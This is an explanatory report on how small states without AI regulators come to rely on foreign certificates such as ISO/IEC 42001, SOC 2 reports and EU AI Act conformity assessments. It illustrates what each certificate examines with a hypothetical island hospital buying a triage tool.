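# Foreign certification bodies as substitutes for AI regulators in small states

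## What is a certificate, and who stands behind it?

A certificate is a written assurance from an outside organisation that a product, service or company meets stated requirements. Makers of boilers, toys and surgical equipment have long used certificates to sell across borders, and companies that sell artificial intelligence have begun to do the same. Large jurisdictions usually also have a public regulator that can examine the product, order it off the market or fine the seller. Many small states have no authority able to examine an AI system, so a foreign certificate may be the only check by anyone other than the seller. Its value depends on what the issuer examined and who is accountable for mistakes.

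There is no single definition of "small state", though most organisations start from population. The World Bank's formal threshold is 1.5 million people, and its *Small States and Small States Forum Members* (2024) lists 40 countries as small, from Tuvalu to Estonia. Ten somewhat larger countries, including Jamaica and Botswana, bring the Small States Forum to 50 members, and since its *Small States Update* (2025) the Bank has used the lower-case "small states" for all 50. The Commonwealth also starts from 1.5 million but adds some larger countries with similar problems, so it counts 32 of its 56 members as small, according to the Commonwealth Scholarship Commission's *Small Commonwealth States*.

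In this report, a small state is any country or self-governing territory whose size or budget rules out a specialist AI regulator. Population is only a rough guide to this. The World Bank's list of small states includes Estonia, Malta and Cyprus, which share in the European Union's regulatory system, and leaves out self-governing territories. Larger countries can also be short of regulatory staff. Azatyan's 2020 *WHO Good Reliance Practices (and examples in pharmacovigilance and lot release)* reports that about a third of national medical-products regulators have limited capacity for their core work.

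A hypothetical hospital on an island of 90,000 people wants to buy a foreign AI triage tool, which uses patients' symptoms and vital signs to rank how urgently they should see a doctor. The island's health ministry has nobody whose job is to examine software. The seller sends a folder of papers.

| Paper | Who issued it | What the issuer looked at |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of conformity, with a CE mark on the product | The seller | The seller's own file on the tool, against EU law |
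| EU certificate for the tool | A notified body (a certifier that an EU member state has designated) | The tool's technical documents and the seller's quality system |
| ISO 13485 and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates | A certifier | Procedures for making medical devices and for protecting information |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certifier | Procedures for managing AI |
| SOC 2 report | An accountancy firm | Controls over data in the seller's cloud service |
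| Accuracy report | The seller's staff, or a laboratory | The tool's rankings of past patients |
| Letter from a hospital abroad | A customer | That hospital's own trial of the tool |

The tool comes with EU papers because it is probably a medical device. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), from IMDRF, a forum of national device regulators, defines medical devices to include software that its maker intends for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment.

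### Who did the assessing

Every paper in the folder rests on some form of conformity assessment, which the standard vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. One certificate may therefore rest on a numerical accuracy threshold, while another that looks just as formal rests on a requirement to have a policy.

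The vocabulary classifies assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the seller checks its own product and signs the result, as in a declaration of conformity. A report by an outside consultant who works on the seller's behalf and under its control is also first-party, even if it is on the consultant's letterhead.

The CE mark on a high-risk AI system does not always mean that an outside body assessed it. Kuch and Kirmes, of Germany's accreditation body DAkkS, explain in *AI Certification* that the EU AI Act has two routes for these systems, self-declaration and assessment by a notified body, and that either can lead to the mark. If a notified body took part, its four-digit number normally appears beside the mark.

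Second-party assessment is done by someone with an interest in using the product, such as the foreign hospital that ran its own trial. ISO/IEC also includes government purchasing offices and regulators who enforce consumer-protection law in this group. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Certification is by definition a third-party activity, which excludes both the tool's sellers and the people who will depend on it. A certifier in Munich can be impartial about the triage tool and have no reason to ask how well it works for the island's patients.

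### What the assessor looked at

Testing measures something by a set procedure. For the triage tool, a laboratory might run several thousand old patient records through the software and count how many urgent cases it ranked as able to wait. In an inspection, a qualified person examines the object and decides whether it meets the requirements, sometimes relying largely on professional judgement. Reading the tool's technical file would be an example of inspection.

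A management-system certificate concerns the organisation. Auditors visit the seller, interview staff and sample records to check whether the company has certain procedures and follows them. ISO 13485, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are all of this kind. A seller could hold all three without any error by the certifier, even if one of its tools performed badly.

A product certificate covers a particular product, type or version. To issue one, a certifier can combine laboratory tests, document inspection and an audit of the maker. Kuch and Kirmes write that these methods are unevenly developed for AI. They say neural networks must mostly be assessed indirectly, through management systems and monitoring, because there are still no agreed measures of properties such as robustness.

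Every certificate also has a scope, meaning the part of the organisation, or the version and use of the product, that it covers. If the EU certificate covers version 3 of the triage tool for adults in emergency departments, and the island hospital installs version 4 and uses it on children, the certificate does not cover what the hospital is doing.

A SOC 2 report, by contrast, comes from a firm of certified public accountants, which examines a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026) describes it as the report most cloud software companies have to provide during a sale, often because a customer's security questionnaire ends with a request for it.

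A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one moment. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also examine whether the controls worked over a period, usually six to twelve months and at least three, according to arc42's *SOC 2*. Strictly speaking, either report is an accountant's opinion, not a certificate, and the accreditation system described below does not cover it.

Unlike a one-page ISO certificate, the accountants' full report contains their tests and the results, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A careful reader at the hospital could therefore see which controls failed, but not whether the tool ranks patients correctly. The seller may share the report only with parties such as customers, regulators and suppliers (CPA Practice Advisor, 2017), so the island's ministry might see it but the island's newspaper would not.

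### The chain of trust

An ISO certificate depends on a chain of four elements, beginning with the standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards but does not certify anyone, so a company that calls itself "certified by ISO" is wrong.

The second link is the certifier, a private firm or public body that audits the applicant and signs the certificate. Certifiers that audit management systems must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, and those that certify products must meet ISO/IEC 17065. A supplement, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), sets further conditions for anyone issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

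An accreditation body examines the certifier and formally confirms that it is competent, impartial and consistent for specific tasks. There is usually one such body per country, such as DAkkS in Germany or UKAS in the United Kingdom. In the EU these bodies act with government authority, and *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), published by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, describes accreditation as "the last level of public control" in the system. Elsewhere an accreditation body's authority can come from contracts or market acceptance.

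This third link is also optional. ISO says that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it may still be reputable. Two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates can therefore look alike even though an accreditation body has checked only one of the issuers. A buyer can search IAF CertSearch, an international database, but DAkkS's *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* states that certifiers need not list their certificates there. A buyer who finds no entry has reason to write to the certifier, but can't conclude anything from the missing entry alone.

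The last link joins the accreditation bodies to one another. Until the end of 2025 they had two world associations, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which dealt mainly with certification, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), which dealt with laboratories and inspection. A single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, replaced both on 1 January 2026 (Global ACI, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations*, 2026). It adopted its present short name, Global ACI, in April (Global ACI, 2026). Its members come from 142 countries, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*. Individual certifiers cannot join.

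Old marks remain valid during the transition, and the new one is late. *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026), from Australia's accreditation body, NATA, attributes the delay to unfinished trademark registration. So an IAF logo on a current certificate need not worry the island hospital.

Certificates are recognised across borders through a multilateral arrangement run by Global ACI. Accreditation bodies evaluate each other against a common standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and those that pass agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. If DAkkS has accredited the Munich certifier, its counterpart in Singapore or Brazil accepts that the certifier is as competent as one it had examined itself. Global ACI's *World Accreditation Day 2026* (2026), a brochure that Suriname's standards bureau has on its website, describes the arrangement as "Accredited once, results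 trusted worldwide."

It is unclear how far that promise binds a government. The CEN-CENELEC report calls the recognition agreements binding under international law. Global ACI, though, describes its arrangement as an agreement between accreditation bodies, and its launch release advised regulators to prepare to cite the arrangement in their laws and regulations. They would not need to do so if the arrangement already bound them. Governments that want a legal obligation make a separate agreement, as Australia and the United Kingdom have done for some medical-device certificates. So the Munich certificate has legal force on the island only if a local law or treaty gives it some; otherwise, the hospital accepts it by choice.

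The duties in the chain follow the contracts. The seller contracts with the certifier and pays it. The certifier must satisfy its accreditation body, which must satisfy its foreign peers. A notified body also answers to the member state that designated it.

The island hospital's only contract is with the seller. ISO/IEC states that the assurance in a certificate "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", though a national court might still find a certifier liable. If the hospital wants to complain, ISO directs it to the certifier, offers to help the two sides talk, and accepts no liability.

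### Reliance, and the rest of a regulator's job

Regulators often use each other's work, a practice the medical-products field calls reliance. Under the World Health Organization's definition, which IMDRF adopts, an authority practising reliance gives significant weight to another body's assessment in reaching its own decision, and "remains independent, responsible and accountable" for that decision. The other body can be a foreign regulator or a certifier. Recognition goes further, because the authority accepts the foreign decision with little or no review. It should first have evidence that the foreign requirements satisfy its own.

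Singapore shows how reliance on foreign approvals works when a country has its own regulator. Its Health Sciences Authority offers a shorter route to registration for devices that a recognised foreign regulator has approved, provided the intended use in Singapore is essentially the same as the approved one. The applicant submits proof of the approval and a technical summary. The authority can ask for more information, and it makes the final decision.

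On the island, a purchasing officer reads the folder and signs the order. No authority has made a decision it could be held to, though from a distance the purchase looks like reliance. In this report, a relying state is a country that accepts a foreign certificate in place of its own examination, whether a statute provides for this or officials and buyers do it only out of habit.

Examining a product before sale is only one part of a regulator's job. The basic duties in WHO's (2017) model framework for medical device regulators range from publishing the law and registering products to import controls, incident reporting, safety alerts and the withdrawal of unsafe devices. PAHO's *The WHO global benchmarking tool (GBT)* adds licensing, inspection and laboratory testing for medical products generally. The comparison with a certifier below covers only the functions an AI regulator would also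 need.

| Function | Does a certifier do it? |
|---|---|
| Sets the rules | Rarely. It applies a standard or scheme, though some certifiers own schemes |
| Examines before sale | Yes, within the scope of the certificate |
| Inspects afterwards | In part. It repeats audits of its own client, but has no access to importers, hospitals or uncertified sellers |
| Watches for incidents | In part. It may review its client's records of incidents, but it does not collect reports from a country's users |
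| Recalls products | No. It can suspend or withdraw its own certificate |
| Punishes | No, beyond the loss of the certificate |
| Hears complaints | In part, about whether its client still meets the standard |

Almost all the overlap is in the second row. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) advises countries to use foreign authorities' work of that sort where they can and to spend their own effort on what no foreign authority can do for them, such as collecting incident reports, conducting market surveillance and overseeing local distribution.

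Suppose a nurse on the island notices, six months after the purchase, that the triage tool keeps ranking older patients with chest pain as able to wait. The nurse can tell the seller and write to the certifier in Munich, which might look into it at the next audit and might even suspend the certificate. But the software would keep running in the island's emergency room until the hospital turned it off, and a clinic across the bay with the same tool might never hear of the problem.

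## How do countries without an AI regulator come to rely on foreign certificates?

The island hospital is hypothetical, but most Caribbean governments are in a similar position. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) has fifteen members, most with well under a million people. None had a binding national AI law in July 2026, according to *Toward Harmonized AI Policies and Recommendations for the Caribbean* (2026), the final report of the Caribbean AI Task Force, a panel set up by the region's telecommunications ministers. The Task Force concluded that the use of AI in the region is therefore "largely subject to the standards and practices of foreign providers". If one of these companies holds a certificate, it includes the certificate with its sales material, and the customer decides how much to trust it.

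Governments are adopting AI without waiting for laws. ICT Pulse, a Caribbean technology publication, reports that officials at a ports meeting in Barbados want AI to predict ship arrivals and help manage customs clearance. Trinidad and Tobago is building AI into the system that tracks its labour market.

### How much capacity small states have

Data-protection law is a rough guide to who in the region could question a foreign AI company, because data-protection offices already deal with companies that process local people's information, often from abroad. In some places these offices also oversee AI. The Task Force listed the status of data-protection law in each CARICOM member.

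| Position | Members |
|---|---|
| Law in force, with a commissioner or working office | The Bahamas, Barbados, Jamaica |
| Law enacted, no supervisory office listed | Saint Lucia, St Kitts and Nevis |
| Law only partly in force, or its enforcement body not working | Antigua and Barbuda, Belize, Grenada, Guyana, Trinidad and Tobago |
| Law passed in 2003 but never brought into force | St Vincent and the Grenadines |
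| Draft law | Suriname |
| No national law | Dominica, Haiti, Montserrat (UK arrangements cover it in part) |

Eleven members have passed a law, but only three have an office that could enforce one. Trinidad and Tobago has a ministry with artificial intelligence in its title, but no functioning data-protection regulator. The Task Force drew on legal surveys from 2024 and 2025, so the situation in a country or two may have changed since then. The count of three may also be too high, because the table records whether an office exists, not whether anyone in it could understand a technical file.

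National strategies are even rarer. In early 2026 no CARICOM member had adopted a standalone AI strategy, and the Task Force found no reported strategy work for ten of the fifteen. The region scores better on its ability to use AI than to govern it. In a 2023 index by the consultancy Oxford Insights, sixteen Caribbean countries averaged about 51 out of 100 for data and infrastructure and about 33 for government readiness.

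The Cayman Islands, a British territory of 89,000 people, has decided against building an AI regulator. Tamsin Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI strand of the territory's digital strategy, calls a standalone AI regulator "illogical at our scale" in *When the framework doesn't fit*, a 2026 opinion article. The territory has a small civil service, but its financial industry handles globally significant transactions, and its residents use the same platforms as people in London or New York.

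The plan is to add AI to the work of existing bodies. The financial services regulator understands risk-based rules, and the Office of the Ombudsman has experience with cross-border compliance. Deasey-Weinstein is also building a network of people to consult, including the leadership of AI Singapore, Malta's national AI coordinator and the team at Digital Isle of Man. Officials in a small place can move quickly because there are few enough decision-makers to meet in one room.

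Deasey-Weinstein does not propose relying on foreign certificates. But a financial regulator that took on AI in this way would probably still have nobody who could test a model, so it would need evidence from outside. Its powers would also normally cover only the firms it licenses. If the triage tool were on sale in Cayman, the financial regulator could do little, and the Ombudsman would be dealing with a complaint after the fact.

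### Larger countries also leave most of the checking to companies

Places with far more staff have not solved this problem either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules on general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots, in twenty jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer of their own, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the EU. It identifies 136 provisions that direct somebody to evaluate a system or check claims about it.

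Of the 136 provisions, ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. Some offer a choice, so the two groups overlap. Only six provisions are in binding law, and two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require the company that built the model to have it evaluated. The rest are in guidance, strategy documents or bills.

Most of the rules also name a kind of test without specifying the benchmark or the failing score. If a small state borrowed such a rule and accepted a foreign test result as proof of compliance, the foreign tester, or the seller who hired the tester, would in effect choose the pass mark.

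These jurisdictions are larger or richer than most small states, and Schwab and colleagues warn against generalising from them. They also recorded only what documents require, not what officials and companies do. A narrow medical product such as the triage tool could fall outside the scope of their study. Still, a ministry with two technical staff is unlikely to be stricter than Japan.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) reviewed 24 countries and rated most of them as relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in safety evaluation, and in verification and compliance. Even a country with an AI office may therefore lack people who can evaluate AI systems, and may look abroad for them.

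The independent assessment that Schwab and colleagues found came mostly from financial supervision and data protection, where an authority already had power over the companies concerned. A small state can come to rely on foreign certificates through such a supervisor, through a law that accepts them, through a purchasing office that asks for them, or because they come with the product.

### A law accepts them

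The most formal route is a statute or regulation that accepts a foreign certificate as meeting a local requirement. Some countries have such rules for medical devices, and Singapore's shorter registration route works on a similar principle. For AI, the closest documented case is a proposal from the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone with its own data-protection law and commissioner.

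The Dubai International Financial Centre's Regulation 10 (2023) governs personal data processed by autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, and was meant to involve certification from the start. *B3. Dubai International Financial Centre* (2024), the centre's submission to the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of privacy regulators, describes an advisory committee of outside experts working on a process for systems used in high-risk processing. By the beginning of 2026 the rules had both general and system-specific certification requirements, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's guide *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026).

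Under this arrangement the commissioner accredits certification bodies to examine the systems, so the commissioner does not have to examine every one. Schwab and colleagues call this the most explicit third-party certification structure in their sample, and note that it rests on powers the commissioner already had. They also point out that the certification framework mostly requires assessments. The substantive conditions, such as the requirement that people keep control of a system, are in the older data-protection regulations.

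In mid-2026 the centre proposed going further with a new Regulation 11, which would let the commissioner recognise outside accreditation and certification schemes. Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy*, a law firm's summary of the proposal, suggests that a system with a robust certificate from a recognised scheme might not need a separate DIFC certification from the beginning. The consultation closed on 18 July 2026.

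Regulators call this recognition. Somebody would have to examine each outside scheme once, compare its requirements with the centre's own, and watch for changes. That is far less work than examining each product, and a small office might manage it. The commissioner could also refuse a scheme, or drop one that had performed badly, for the whole country, which a purchasing officer acting alone cannot do.

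In November 2026 the centre announced that it was the first financial centre in the world to receive ISO/IEC 42001 certification (Emirates 24|7, *DIFC becomes first financial centre to achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance*, 2026). If the commissioner is later asked to recognise schemes built on that standard, the centre will have a small stake in the standard's reputation.

Few small states have a comparable clause, and CARICOM's members have no binding AI law that could contain one. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria, both large countries, would instead have a domestic regulator accredit AI auditors, but neither had passed by the end of July 2026. Malta set up its own certification scheme. A government that cannot write an AI law cannot write a careful rule about foreign AI certificates either, so the states with the least capacity are the least able to use the route that gives them the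 most control. Some may first accept a foreign certificate for an AI product under a health law that doesn't mention AI.

### A buyer asks for them

Governments can set conditions for what they buy without passing a law. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI, for example, uses check sheets to require conformity assessment and testing, with verification before release and again after any major update to the model. The second check addresses cases such as a hospital running version 4 of a model with a certificate for version 3. Schwab and colleagues note that the requirements are formally mandatory but bind only companies that sell to the government.

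Trinidad and Tobago has reached a similar but much simpler idea. UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), which concerns a United Nations programme on AI risks in eleven countries and territories, credits people there with recognising that governments can use procurement to control AI before they regulate it. Officials can ask a seller hard questions before signing a contract, when the seller has the most reason to answer. UNDP warns that accountability is much harder to add once a government relies on a system to make decisions.

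UNDP's account doesn't mention certificates, so it doesn't show that Trinidad and Tobago demands them. But asking hard questions can easily lead a country to rely on certificates. The Task Force observes that no single CARICOM member has the market share to demand a customised audit from a multinational AI company. If a ministry asks for its own audit of a triage tool, the company will therefore probably refuse and send a copy of an audit it has already paid for. The ministry can then accept that audit or do without the tool.

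Sellers encourage buyers to rely on certificates. Aventra Group, a Malaysian technology company, announced in October 2026 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification in addition to its ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 report. In its press release, which appears in LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), the company promises that clients can "entirely bypass these multi-month vendor review cycles on day one". A certificate may well shorten a review, but a buyer who skipped the review altogether would know something about the seller's procedures without knowing how the product works on the buyer's own data.

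Purchasing terms also cover only what the government buys. If the island's health ministry wrote good terms, they would benefit the public hospital but not the private clinic.

### A supervisor expects them

Small states usually regulate banks even when they don't regulate AI companies. In February, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE, 2026) issued guidance on consumer protection and the responsible use of AI for the financial institutions it licenses. Schwab and colleagues found that the guidance contains some of the country's strongest evaluation duties, including an annual cybersecurity review of outside AI suppliers by qualified external parties. They describe this as ordinary vendor risk management, extended to AI because banks now buy AI from vendors.

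A central bank has no direct authority over an AI company in California, but it can impose requirements on a bank that wants to use the company's product, and the bank passes them on in its contract. This also works for a supervisor in a very small country, provided the supplier values the customer enough to cooperate.

The demand can be firmer than its wording suggests. Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector*, a law firm's article, describes the principles as non-binding but says they set clear expectations. A bank has good reason to take these seriously because it needs its licence. An expert on Japan whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed went further, saying that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

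The guidance does not specify a foreign certificate, but in a small market the qualified external party will often be a foreign firm, and a supplier with hundreds of customers will prefer to send them all the same report. The obvious choice would be a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Either might partly answer a question about cybersecurity, but a supervisor could not use it to judge whether a credit model rejects applicants it should accept.

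The Cayman plan seems most likely to lead to this route. It suits places where finance is a large part of the economy and the financial supervisor is the country's best-staffed regulator. The data-protection version is less widely available, since only three CARICOM members have an office that could use it.

### Nobody asks for anything more

In the last route, reliance develops without a government decision. A company gets a product certified because European rules or a large customer require it, then sells the same product in a small state where nobody requires certification. A buyer there sees the mark, takes it as evidence that someone competent has checked the product, and goes ahead with the purchase.

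The Task Force describes a broader version of this process. It argues that rules and technical standards written in forums where the Caribbean has no seat "will nonetheless apply to the region by default", through trade agreements, data-transfer rules and the terms of service of foreign AI companies. The Task Force counts fewer than ten AI-native companies in the Caribbean, so the region has few alternatives to imported products.

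But a product may arrive without its paperwork. Schwab and colleagues discuss an argument that AI differs from data protection in this way. When the EU's privacy law took effect, companies rebuilt their data systems to comply and had little reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. With AI, the model can stay the same everywhere while the documents vary, so a company can give European customers a full file and everyone else the legal minimum. They also cite the opposite view, that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI work on the model itself and so benefit users everywhere. Each view could be right for some products. The island might get triage software that a European assessor had examined, but not the document that lists the patients it was tested on.

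A local seller may also have a foreign certificate. In July 2026 Dynascale, a technology group in Douglas on the Isle of Man, was believed to be the island's first organisation certified to ISO/IEC 42001, according to iomtoday.co.im's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026). The British Assessment Bureau's audit, which also covered information security, found no non-conformances. Dynascale sells AI and workforce-management systems to hotels, shops, builders and shipping firms. The certificate gives a hotel manager in Douglas some assurance about a local supplier from an auditor the island's government did not appoint.

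This route is the hardest to document because no rule or contract clause sets it out. The Caribbean evidence shows that local checks are missing, but not how often buyers ask for a certificate instead. Some surely ask for nothing, which is less careful than demanding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and filing it unread.

### The case for reliance

People who favour relying on foreign assessments usually argue first from cost. Deasey-Weinstein points out that the EU set aside roughly €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act and still fell behind. Its high-risk rules were delayed, and only 8 of 27 member states had named a single point of contact. A territory of 89,000 people cannot run a similar system for a proportionally smaller sum, because much of the expense is fixed, and examining a triage tool takes about as much expertise for one hospital as for a thousand.

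The second argument, which underlies WHO's advice to use foreign assessments where possible, is that small states have few trained staff and often lose them. The Task Force considers emigration of skilled workers a persistent problem in the Caribbean, but cautions that the usual estimates come from research published in 2006. A ministry that trained one AI examiner could lose all its examining capacity if that person took another job.

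Speed matters to officials as well as to sellers. ICT Pulse raises concerns about the lack of rules but argues that Caribbean countries cannot hold back AI until perfect regulations exist. If a hospital is short of emergency doctors, a two-year wait for a local assessment also harms patients.

Trade is another reason to rely on foreign certificates. Companies that operate in several countries want to prove the same thing only once, and Hadef & Partners says Dubai's proposed recognition power would make this easier for them. Foreign certificates can also help companies based in small places sell abroad. A certificate from an Isle of Man government office might mean little to a buyer in Singapore, but one to an international standard needs less explanation.

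These arguments are good reasons not to build a small European-style regulator on every island, but weaker reasons to trust a particular certificate, since each assumes that the foreign assessor checked what the small state would have checked. One reason to doubt this is the Task Force's finding that speech and language models perform measurably worse on Caribbean English and Creoles than on the dialects they were built around. Ramlal (2025) similarly argues in *Integrating Caribbean realities into global AI safety policies* that wealthier nations with large computing and data resources heavily influence what counts as "safety". A certifier in Munich could thoroughly assess a triage tool that takes spoken descriptions of symptoms without ever testing it on a recording from Castries or Port-au-Prince.

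WHO's advice also assumes a regulator whose staff can turn to incident reports and local inspections once they stop repeating foreign assessments. Where a certificate comes in by default, there may be no such staff, in which case a CE mark on a triage tool frees no one in the health ministry to do this work.

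## What do the certificates now on offer for AI examine?

Three kinds of assessment are specific to AI. Certifiers audit a company's procedures against ISO/IEC 42001. From December 2027, EU law will require an assessment of each high-risk AI system, often carried out by the company selling it. Several US states have passed laws on independent audits of AI models and their developers.

### ISO/IEC 42001

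ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work with AI. ANAB, an American accreditation body, says on its page *ISO/IEC 42001* that the system's design depends on the organisation's size and structure, and on whether it develops, provides or uses AI. The company that sells the triage tool and the hospital that buys it could therefore both earn a certificate.

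Schellman's *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024), a certifier's guide, outlines the requirements in clauses 4 to 10 of the standard. The company must work out whom its AI affects and decide which parts of the business the management system will cover (clause 4). Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities (clause 5). The company must then plan how to assess risks, set objectives and select safeguards (clause 6), and provide the necessary staff, skills and documents (clause 7). It must carry out its plans (clause 8), check the results through internal audits and management reviews (clause 9), and correct what went wrong (clause 10).

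ISO's AI standard has the same outline as its standards on quality and information security, so a company that already holds those certificates will find much of the audit familiar. The new part is the AI impact assessment, in which the company must consider what its system could do to individuals, groups and society. The triage tool's seller might write that the tool could rank an urgent patient too low, estimate how often this would happen, and say what a nurse should do about it. An auditor can check that the assessment exists and that the company acted on it, but does not independently estimate how often the error would happen.

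The standard also has a list of 38 controls, or safeguards, under nine headings.

| Heading | Controls | What an auditor might look at in the triage tool's seller |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | The AI policy, and when managers last reviewed it |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Who is responsible for the tool, and how staff can report a concern |
| Resources | 5 | Records of the data, software, computers and staff behind the tool |
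| Impact assessment | 4 | The written assessment of how the tool could harm patients |
| System life cycle | 9 | Design records, test plans and results, release approvals, monitoring, logs |
| Data | 5 | Where the patient records came from, and how staff checked their quality |
| Information for others | 4 | The user manual, and the procedure for telling customers about incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | The seller's rules for its own use of AI |
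| Suppliers and customers | 3 | How contracts divide responsibility between the seller, its suppliers and the hospital |

The life-cycle controls come closest to checking whether the tool works. One of them requires the company to decide how it will verify and validate a system, but the company chooses the criteria. Suppose one seller requires its tool to recognise 90% of urgent patients and the tool recognises 91%, while a competitor requires 99% and its tool recognises 98%. The competitor has the better tool but must explain a failed test to the auditor.

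A company can also leave controls out, but it must compare its safeguards with the list and record in a "statement of applicability" which controls it has adopted, which it has not, and why. For example, a hospital that buys all its AI can sensibly leave out controls on development. The certificate does not normally list the omissions, so a buyer who wants to know about them also needs the statement.

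Certifiers audit AI management systems in the same cycle as other management systems. In stage 1, auditors read the company's documents and decide whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether staff do what the documents describe and whether the procedures achieve their purpose. The company must correct any major failure before the certifier issues the certificate, but it only needs a plan to correct a minor one. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which may cover only part of the system, and reassess the whole system before the certificate expires.

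The company chooses the scope as well. Salesforce, an American maker of business software, publishes its certificates on a compliance website, where the title of its *ISO 42001:2023* lists three names: Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI. "Salesforce AI Platform" is so broad that a buyer would need the full scope statement to find out which models and services it includes. Slack AI adds features such as summaries to Slack, a workplace chat program. Agentforce is a product for building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as answering customers' requests. If the island's tax office used Agentforce to build an agent for taxpayers, the certificate would cover how Salesforce manages Agentforce, not whether the agent gave correct answers about tax.

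Another version of Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* certificate title adds GIA2H, an abbreviation that few buyers would recognise. Neither title contains a version number or mentions Tableau, the company's data-analysis software. A ministry that uses Tableau's AI features therefore could not assume from the title that the certificate covers them.

Certificates also do not pass from a supplier to its customers. The triage tool might run on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman. AWS says the certificate covers its management of named services, and that a customer is not "automatically certified by association". The triage seller could use the AWS certificate to make its own audit easier, but could not present it as its own. AWS also says its certificate is valid in all countries with a member of the IAF, the former association of accreditation bodies,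 which might exclude a small state with no accreditation body of its own.

Companies tend to describe these certificates accurately, though in slightly grand terms. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, called its certificate independent validation that it had a framework to identify, assess and mitigate risks. In its brochure *AI management system certification* (2024), the certifier BSI offers to certify that clients are "aligned to the global standard for managing AI development". Neither company claimed that an auditor had tested a model. The certificate also stays valid when the developer releases a new model that no auditor has seen.

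### The EU's assessment of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, by contrast, sets requirements for the system itself, covering risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, is responsible for meeting them.

These requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking. The second covers AI that is itself a product or a product's safety component, where EU product law already requires a third party to assess the product. Under Article 43, the type of system determines who assesses it.

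| Type of system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Other high-risk biometric systems | A notified body, or a public authority if the users are police, immigration or asylum services | 2 December 2027 |
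| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | 2 August 2028 |

Most stand-alone systems are in the first row. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, describes the self-assessment procedure in its guidance. The provider checks its own quality-management system and compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements. It also confirms that its development process and plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. Then it signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. A bank in a small state that buys a European credit-scoring system in 2028 may therefore see a CE mark on a product that nobody outside the provider has examined. The European Commission can bring notified bodies into these assessments later, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified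 bodies.

Whether a biometric system, such as face recognition, needs assessment by a notified body depends on technical standards. European standards organisations write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission can issue common specifications where those standards are missing or inadequate. A provider that has fully applied either may assess its own biometric system. If neither exists, or the provider has applied only part of a standard, it must go to a notified body. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, not one of these European documents, so a certificate for it does not replace the EU assessment.

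Annex III lists emergency patient triage, and the triage tool is probably also a medical device, which would put it in both high-risk groups. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to deal with such overlaps, and the new text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider must follow the product's route. Medical-device law already requires a notified body for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and that body will have to check the AI requirements in the same assessment.

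This is the most thorough assessment a small state is likely to encounter. The notified body can inspect the data the company used to train and test the system, where its task requires it. It can ask for more tests, and must run its own if the company's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model. The 2026 amendment added an assessment of the company's quality-management system, followed by continuing surveillance.

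None of this applies yet. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements by sixteen months for Annex III uses and by a year for products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of assessment arrangements in the member states. Article 113 sets no separate date for a system in both groups, so a cautious seller of triage software would prepare for the earlier date.

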